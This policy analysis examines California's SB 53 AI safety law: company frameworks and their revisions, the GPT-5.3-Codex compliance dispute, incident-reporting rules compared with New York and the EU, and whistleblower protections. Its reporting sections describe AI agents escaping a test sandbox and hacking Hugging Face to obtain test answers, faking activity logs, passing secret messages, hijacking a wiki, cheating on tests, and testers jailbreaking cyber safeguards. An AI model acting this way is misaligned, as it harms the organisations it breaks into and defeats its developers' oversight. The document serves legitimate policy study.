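Most of the companies that SB 53 targets had safety policies on their websites before the law took effect on 1 January 2026. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. California's legislators acknowledged this in the bill's findings, where they called publishing a framework an industry best practice but complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The useful comparison is therefore between the documents that companies wrote for the law and the ones they already had. New York's law takes effect a year later, so there are no documents written for it to compare yet.

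### The first frameworks written for SB 53

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with California's law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of the framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. When it endorsed the bill, the company had said that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers were already doing.

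On 28 May 2026, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published a framework written for the law. Whether that was late depends on whether its older voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, satisfied the law in the meantime. OpenAI said in February that it was complying, and its critics treated the older policy as legally binding. But the *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above SB 53's thresholds. Although OpenAI noted that its safeguards also addressed many smaller harms, a policy written around thousands of deaths might not explain how the company would handle the risk of an attack that killed 200.

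Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all had voluntary policies that could have served as their frameworks in early 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any covered company failed to publish a framework, because SB 53 doesn't provide for a public list of covered companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that there are about five to eight, but it also claims that no current model reaches the compute threshold, in which case the law would cover nobody. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently think it covers them, since they wrote documents to comply with it. Another large company without a framework could be breaking the law, or it might never have trained a model above the threshold.

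### OpenAI's voluntary and legal frameworks

OpenAI now has two overlapping documents, the Preparedness Framework and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI names the newer document as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. The table compares the two and also draws on OpenAI's account of how it applied the Preparedness Framework in February 2026.

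| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53 and the EU code) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risk thresholds | High and Critical | Three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control; manipulation still exploratory |
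| Decision on release | An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient | No release unless the remaining risk is acceptable; the same group's advice informs the justification |
| Outside evaluation | Four outside organisations tested the February 2026 model | Outside tests and experts inform decisions "as available and appropriate" |
| Internal use | Safeguards against misbehaving models at High cyber capability, with a dispute over when they apply | Covered "in some cases", for risks from models circumventing oversight |

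The lower threshold for harm is the clearest sign that the law changed what OpenAI wrote. The company also included tiers for loss of control in the legal document, although it calls most of them exploratory. Much of the rest resembles what OpenAI had written before. For example, the middle tier for cyber offence repeats the older definition of High capability almost word for word. The document covers harmful manipulation because the EU code requires developers to consider it. Anthropic's list of risks, written for California, doesn't include it.

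The legal document also leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The company uses a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. To prove that OpenAI broke this framework, a prosecutor would have to show that the company hadn't really made such a judgment, which is much harder than showing that it had skipped a test it had promised to run.

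### Changing a framework after promising to follow it

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. The 30-day deadline for publishing and justifying a change applies only to a "material modification". The law doesn't define that term, as Zhu notes in *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks.

If a company promises in its framework to pause development of any model that lacks adequate safeguards, it breaks the law and risks a fine by continuing to develop such a model. It can lawfully continue if it deletes the promise first, and it then has 30 days to publish the new text with its reasons. The wording appears to let the company release a model under the new rules before publishing them. The company would still have to publish a transparency report with the model, and that report could not mislead people about whether the company was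 complying with its framework.

Anthropic made almost the same change in February 2026, but to a document it hadn't written for SB 53. Its Responsible Scaling Policy began in 2023 as a voluntary commitment. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, rewrote the policy comprehensively and dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

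If the pledge had been part of Anthropic's legal framework, SB 53 would have given the company until 26 March to publish the new text and explain the change. The law would not have blocked the change or required outside approval. If the pledge was only in the voluntary policy, the 30-day rule probably didn't apply. But SB 53 defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a court could decide that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits the definition too. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers both documents either way.

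In December, Anthropic argued that under the law, transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, 2025). The company later abandoned its pause pledge, but did so publicly. It has published a redline, a copy with every change marked, for each revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2.

Readers can see exactly what changed in Anthropic's voluntary policy, but they have to trust the company's own log for changes to the framework that SB 53 makes binding. In that framework, Anthropic promises to log material updates with a justification within 30 days, and the log describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the website that hosts them.

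According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute's latest safety index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned similar pledges to pause development near certain danger points. This fits the ceiling reading, but it is weaker evidence about SB 53, because companies made many of these pledges before the law existed and may never have put them in the documents it covers.

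### How much of a revision the public can see

Researchers have mostly scored frameworks as they stood on a given day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which Zhu calls the most thorough of these assessments, scored twelve developers against 65 criteria. It also noted that, without a log of changes, outsiders can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it.

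To measure that problem, Zhu collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed, and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence, as replacing "we will test" with "we may test" would. He then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

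Companies made clear what had happened to the commitment for 36 percent of material changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned the commitment or its general type but not what had happened to it. They didn't mention the remaining 30 percent. Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies left 70 percent of weakenings unclear or unmentioned, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. If staff were only forgetting details outside their own area, they should have overlooked both kinds about equally often. The gap is therefore suspicious, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide anything.

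A Claude model from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and spot-checked 45 of the rest, but no second person coded them independently. His corrections mostly made the companies look slightly better, moving 46 changes from "not mentioned" to "partly mentioned", which is some reassurance that the model had not favored them. Several of the revisions predate SB 53, including OpenAI's of April 2025, so the study describes the companies' practices before the law more than the law's effects.

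Zhu's main criticism of SB 53 is that it requires companies to justify changes to their frameworks but not to list them. A company could truthfully write that it had updated its framework "to reflect advances in testing" while cutting five commitments. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every changed commitment. He tested the value of a redline on Anthropic's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, which made five material changes to a set of 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries left two unclear or unmentioned. Such a requirement would cost companies little and would not change the substance of their policies, so it is a plausible next step for a legislature that wants to move gradually.

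### The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance began with a transparency report. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, goes far beyond the summaries that SB 53 requires. OpenAI reported that the model passed 80 percent of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53 percent for its predecessor. Two private firms, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested the model, as did government institutes in the United States and Britain. In about ten hours, the British testers found a prompt that could get past the cyber safeguards on most of the requests they tried, if they repeated it enough times.

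OpenAI published system cards for earlier models in April, July and August 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law did not start the practice. But it gave the contents of later cards new legal significance, because readers could now compare them with a framework that the company was legally bound to follow.

In the card, OpenAI said it was treating a model as High risk for cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but couldn't rule it out. The Preparedness Framework requires several safeguards for models with High capability. If the company uses such a model heavily for its own research, these include protection against misalignment, meaning the model working against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had released the model without these protections and had therefore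 broken SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI denied this. It had written in the system card that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any High-risk cyber model needed the safeguards. It had meant to require them only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

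The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI conceded that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that the model's simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the American testers saw the model make progress over tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

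OpenAI's admission about its monitoring is more awkward for the company. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not be an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal use. OpenAI thus came close to admitting that it lacked safeguards the framework may have required, although under its own narrower interpretation it didn't need them yet. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, thought that the framework wasn't ambiguous and that OpenAI should have followed it or updated it before the release.

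SB 53 doesn't settle whose interpretation counts. It excuses a false statement about compliance if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a failure to comply. OpenAI's sincere belief might therefore protect what it wrote in the system card, but not any failure to install the safeguards. What counts as a violation of a company's own framework "remains legally unclear", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If officials accept a company's later explanation of what it meant, vague promises will do little to constrain it.

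The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. OpenAI could have removed most of the doubt by amending one sentence of its framework and explaining the change.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had reportedly worked independently for days, so OpenAI's defence from February looked much weaker. Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to halt further development until it specifies adequate safeguards. Johnston thought they had, but admitted that the definition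 was open to dispute, since it requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer questions about the threshold, according to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026).

By then the Preparedness Framework was probably no longer the most important document under SB 53. In February, Nolan had described its commitments as legally binding, but in July she called it voluntary. OpenAI copied the disputed definition into the top cyber tier of its new framework, so the legal document now has the same vagueness. The new framework also covers internal use only "in some cases". California could still argue that both documents bind the company, because OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices.

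### What outsiders can check

On 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. The law had been in effect for more than seven months, and her committee had analysed the bill twice.

Anyone can check online whether a company has published a framework, whether the framework addresses the ten topics SB 53 lists, and whether the company released a transparency report with each new model. Companies may remove sensitive material from these documents, but they generally have to describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so that an investigator could look at it later.

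Checking whether a company did what it wrote is much harder. Outsiders can't rerun a test on an unreleased model or inspect the safeguards around it. They also can't read the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send to the state, because the law exempts those from public records requests. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if nobody outside can check its reports. It nevertheless argues that developers have little incentive to mislead, because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use if the claims later prove false. It suggests that companies publish edited versions of the confidential summaries.

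The GPT-5.3-Codex case partly supports their argument. The Midas Project built a serious allegation from public documents alone, but it could do so largely because OpenAI had described the limits of its own monitoring in unusual detail. SB 53 would often have allowed a company to publish only brief summaries, which would have given critics much less evidence. If companies face accusations only when they disclose in detail, they have a reason to write less in the next system card.

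## Reporting to the state and the Hugging Face intrusion

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, neither of which the public sees. The office said the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the law's threshold for a report.

### What developers must report and when

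Arnold and Llerena (2026) of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define a critical safety incident exactly as SB 53 does. Three of the four kinds of incident, including the theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if they cause actual harm. The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, can count before any harm occurs, but only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

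The European code sorts what it calls serious incidents by the harm they cause and gives each type its own deadline, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference website about the AI Act.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
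| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident; 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |

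Suppose a developer loses control of a model, the model causes one death, and the danger then passes. The developer would have three days to tell New York, ten to tell the EU and fifteen to tell California. If thieves copied a model's weights without hurting anyone, neither state would require a report, even though the thieves could run the model without its developer's safeguards. A signatory of the European code would have five days to report the theft.

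California's reports can also be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer can choose whether to add information later. The first European report must also describe the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and explain the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

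Members of the public can also report incidents through California's online portal, according to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The emergency office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. It may pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public has no right to see them. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

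### Confidential summaries of internal use

The internal-use summaries are the only regular reports California requires on unreleased models. Arnold and Llerena expect these models to matter more over time, because developers usually have the most capable models before anyone else, may run them with fewer safeguards, and increasingly use them for their own AI research. If that research speeds up, the gap between what companies know and what governments know could widen.

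The summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use that a large developer has made, but SB 53 sets no minimum standard for these assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to make fewer or less rigorous assessments when they must report only those they have made and no rule specifies what these must include. The duty to follow a published framework reduces this problem only somewhat, because the developer decides how much testing to promise.

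The summaries are also too infrequent to serve as a warning system. If they followed calendar quarters, the summary for April to June 2026 would have covered only the period before the Hugging Face intrusion, and the next would not have been due until about October.

The law also restricts who can read the internal-use summaries. The emergency office must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know". The clause that lets officials pass on reports, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lists incident reports and whistleblower reports but not these summaries, so the office has no explicit permission to send a worrying one to the governor or to federal security officials. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since reports on unreleased models are perhaps the most likely to contain information that matters for national security. The restrictions do have a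 purpose, because details of an unreleased model are valuable to rivals and thieves, and companies might write less if they expected more people to read the summaries.

### Applying SB 53 to the intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part and gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and credentials.

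The intrusion injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so the three kinds of incident that require harm don't apply. "Loss of control" is probably the best everyday description of what happened, but under SB 53 a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Whether a developer must report one can therefore depend on whom the model attacks. If the agents had broken into a hospital instead and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report it.

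The remaining kind of incident is deception of the developer. The deception must be aimed at getting around the developer's controls or monitoring, occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and involve materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, Arnold and Llerena found all three elements uncertain.

**Deception.** The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. They might also have simply used every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence at the time showed whether they had tried to hide their actions. The case for deception grew stronger in late August, when, according to Mission Local, a METR investigation found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs is much closer to subverting a developer's monitoring than breaking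 out of a test environment is. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques", but the European code defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including to evade oversight. Faked logs would probably fit that definition.

SB 53 excludes an evaluation only if it was designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, according to AGORA's copy of the law. KQED therefore overstated the exception when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it hadn't planned for an attack on a real company, so they thought the incident arguably fell outside the exception. KQED also left out the deception category when it wrote that developers must report only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm.

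Arnold and Llerena thought **catastrophic risk** was the hardest element to satisfy. They reasoned that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and that the intrusion fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. A reasonable counterargument is that the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Because they did this in an attack on a real company, it is stronger evidence of danger than a good score on a hacking test would be.

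The dispute is over how much risk an event must demonstrate if it caused little or no harm. If any successful autonomous attack qualifies, the words "materially increased" exclude very little. But if an attack must have nearly caused a catastrophe to qualify, the deception category adds little to the category for catastrophes that have already happened. SB 53 doesn't specify which reading is right or the baseline for measuring the increase.

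A developer also has to settle these questions before it files a report. Arnold and Llerena object that this order is backwards, because officials need information about an incident to judge whether a model deceived its developer or whether the public now faces more risk. In the Hugging Face case, much of the evidence of deception came from outside investigators about a month after OpenAI disclosed the incident. If OpenAI had discovered the incident on 21 July, the day of the disclosure, its 15 days to report would have ended on 5 August, well before that evidence appeared.

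### What California's officials said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the state Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local didn't report which element he thought was missing. He spoke before METR published its findings about the faked logs. The attorney general, who enforces SB 53 and could interpret it differently, has opened an investigation.

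The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told the hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company had reached the reporting thresholds when the law passed. So legislators had set the thresholds above anything then known to have happened. Such high thresholds made sense if legislators wanted to hear only about exceptional events, but an autonomous attack on another company was also exceptional. KQED called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of its kind.

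The case counts against the incremental strategy as a way to inform the government, because officials did not get the facts about a serious event through SB 53's incident reporting requirement. OpenAI may have told California informally, since a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but it couldn't identify the model, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged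 that it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

If SB 53 had applied, the public might have learned less from the official report than from these voluntary disclosures. The report would have been exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised yearly summary wasn't due until January 2027. Officials would have benefited most, because they would have received an account that OpenAI could be fined for withholding.

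Anthropic and Meta also reported that their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and Mission Local noted that SB 53 didn't cover those cases either. Nobody outside the companies knows how many more incidents there have been. Developers that have reported none may have had better-behaved models, failed to notice incidents, or chosen not to disclose them.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered it

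Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". Its final text partly supports him. SB 1047 defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm in any of four ways:

- a model acted autonomously in a way that no user had requested;
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights escaped;
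- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used a model without authorisation to cause or materially enable critical harm.

The agents' behaviour fits the description of unrequested autonomous action, and the failure of the test environment fits that of failed controls. The definition didn't require injury or deception and had no exception for evaluations, so OpenAI could not have avoided reporting by arguing that the agents were honest or that the test was meant to produce such behaviour.

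Under SB 1047, OpenAI could still have argued that the intrusion didn't demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm. Arnold and Llerena found a similar element of SB 53 the hardest to satisfy, although SB 1047's damage threshold of $500 million was half of SB 53's. Wiener's claim is plausible because SB 1047 would have removed two of the three obstacles to reporting and lowered the third, but it is too confident because the third would have remained.

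If the bill had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The deadline would have been 24 July at the latest, counting from OpenAI's public statement. The amended RAISE Act would have set the same 72-hour deadline but kept SB 53's narrower definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline alone would not have led to a report.

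Nathan Calvin of Encode made a different argument for SB 1047, telling Mission Local that the bill's audits and duty to take precautions could have started to prevent losses of control. That is harder to assess because the yearly audits would have begun only in 2026. An auditor might not have finished one by July, and could still have missed the flaw even if they had.

### Whether the EU rules covered it

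The EU's reporting requirement doesn't depend on deception or catastrophic risk, so the intrusion comes closer to meeting the EU's definition of a reportable incident than California's. It is still legally unclear whether the type of harm qualifies and whether the AI Act applies to testing.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, as quoted by DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to:

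- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, for which the code sets a five-day deadline. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that, despite the code's deadline, a break-in isn't a serious incident if it caused none of the harms listed in the Act. For Hugging Face, the answer could depend on whether access to its datasets and credentials seriously harmed property or violated rights such as data protection.

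The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reports that specialists therefore doubted the Act applied to the intrusion. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's commentary for the think tank CEP, also points to the testing exemption and connects the Act's reporting duty with market access.

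A Commission official disagreed, telling Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped a test environment and affected the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The facts of this case support the Commission's reading. An attack on a real company's live systems doesn't look much like a closed laboratory test, and one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears to have already been released.

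Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents might not be. That seems fair. The European rules probably covered this event, but a company whose unreleased model did the same thing would have a better argument for not reporting it.

OpenAI's signature on the code strengthens the case for reporting, because signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Unlike SB 53, the code also covers near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't. According to the Future of Life Institute's overview, developers don't have to report a near miss within days, but it can require them to review their safety framework and update their report on the model.

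On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies did so before the Commission could enforce the duties. Their disclosures show that the EU had a working channel to the companies, but not that the companies thought the law required them to use it.

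Later incidents showed that the reporting duty was unclear. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not filed a formal report on the RubyGems security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. OpenAI did file a report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The takeover happened in the spring, but the Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the duty to report without undue delay.

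Even the filing about the wiki doesn't prove that OpenAI thought it had to report. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. A cautious company can therefore file without conceding that it was obliged to.

### Which incidents should be reportable

The Office of Emergency Services defended SB 53's narrow reporting duty. Its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". There is a sensible concern behind this, since AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins and software faults like any other business, and an office that receives hundreds of trivial reports could miss an important one. Other laws already cover data breaches.

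Breach laws mainly apply to the victim. Hugging Face could report the break-in, but only OpenAI knew which model was responsible and how it had behaved during its test. A reporting rule for developers therefore wouldn't simply duplicate breach laws.

The number of reports depends on what triggers them. METR had found earlier that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a duty to report every attempt to get around a test's rules would overwhelm officials with reports. A duty to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems would probably produce far fewer. When Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs, it found three such incidents, according to Hardwareluxx. Searching that many records takes more work than writing three reports, so monitoring could be most of the work of complying with such a rule. The rule would also not cover dangerous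 behaviour that stayed inside the company.

Arnold and Llerena want a broader trigger for reporting. They would require companies to report theft of a model or loss of control even without harm, as well as events that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or failures of safety and security. Deception could still trigger a report but would no longer be necessary. These rules would easily have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. But "unexpected" is vague, and companies and officials would often disagree about it. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the categories by regulation, which would let the law adapt but give unelected officials more power over what companies must report. OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53.

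Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain more detail. Officials can't learn from a short statement how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the agents' instructions encouraged cheating, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether earlier warnings should have alerted it. Answering such questions in the middle of an emergency would take staff away from containing the damage. They therefore suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the company has dealt with the incident, much as the European code already requires. For events that don't need an urgent response, they would accept longer deadlines than today's. They would also give agencies the power to investigate, since officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event.

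For unreleased models, they favour regular reports with minimum standards for the underlying assessments, so that a company can't report less by testing less. They would let companies combine and anonymise some of this information to avoid punishing those that look hardest for problems. This would probably encourage candour, but officials couldn't make a company fix a problem without knowing which company had it.

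Finally, Arnold and Llerena propose sending the information to people who can act on it, including governors, legislators, federal agencies and allied governments. Wider sharing increases the risk of leaking trade secrets or weaknesses that attackers could exploit, so they would pair it with clear confidentiality rules. The AI Act already allows the EU to share information with countries that sign confidentiality agreements. Under such an agreement, the EU could tell the United States about an incident that an American developer did not have to report to any American state.

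## Whistleblower channels

California's officials can also learn about a dangerous model from the people who work on it. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. They said confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 closed part of the gap the letter described.

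### What California employees can report

California already had a general law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. SB 53 widened that protection by creating new duties for developers. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee can now safely tell the authorities that a large developer has ignored its own framework, misled the public about it or failed to report a critical safety incident.

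SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger even if no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" because of a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists and outside safety groups aren't on the list, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

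Suppose a tester on a developer's safety team finds that a new model could probably carry out a billion-dollar cyberattack without human direction. The company's framework allows the release, and her managers go ahead with it. Because her job is to assess such risks, she can tell the attorney general, and the law forbids the company to punish her for it. A contractor who ran the same tests has no such protection, because the section covers only employees. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, points out that California defines "employee" broadly, so he might persuade a court that he was one. An engineer who makes the model run faster and happens to see the results is an employee, but assessing risk isn't her job, so the section doesn't cover her. The general law would protect her if she had reason to think that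 the company had broken its framework, but here it hasn't, so she has no protection if she reports the danger.

It is not entirely clear which employees SB 53 protects as whistleblowers. Its whistleblower provisions count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft causes only a loss of property, which is broader than the definition for company reports. LawAI suggests that anyone working on information security might therefore be covered, but a court could also limit coverage to a small team working on catastrophic risk.

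### The internal channel and the remedies

A large frontier developer must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. It must update the person who made the report each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, for example by displaying a notice at work or by sending them a written notice each year and having them acknowledge it.

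An employee who reports a problem anonymously may still be identifiable if only a few people know about it, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the source. Employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded concern and is then identified could therefore be unprotected.

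An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. She must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate and independent reasons. That favours the employee, because companies usually hold the records that explain a dismissal. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff. It can also award legal fees.

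Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objected that SB 53 doesn't spell out back pay or damages for whistleblowers. LawAI thinks existing labour law provides damages anyway, and SB 53 preserves remedies under other laws. A lawsuit from a well-paid researcher is a much larger threat to a company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million.

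### How legislators narrowed the coverage

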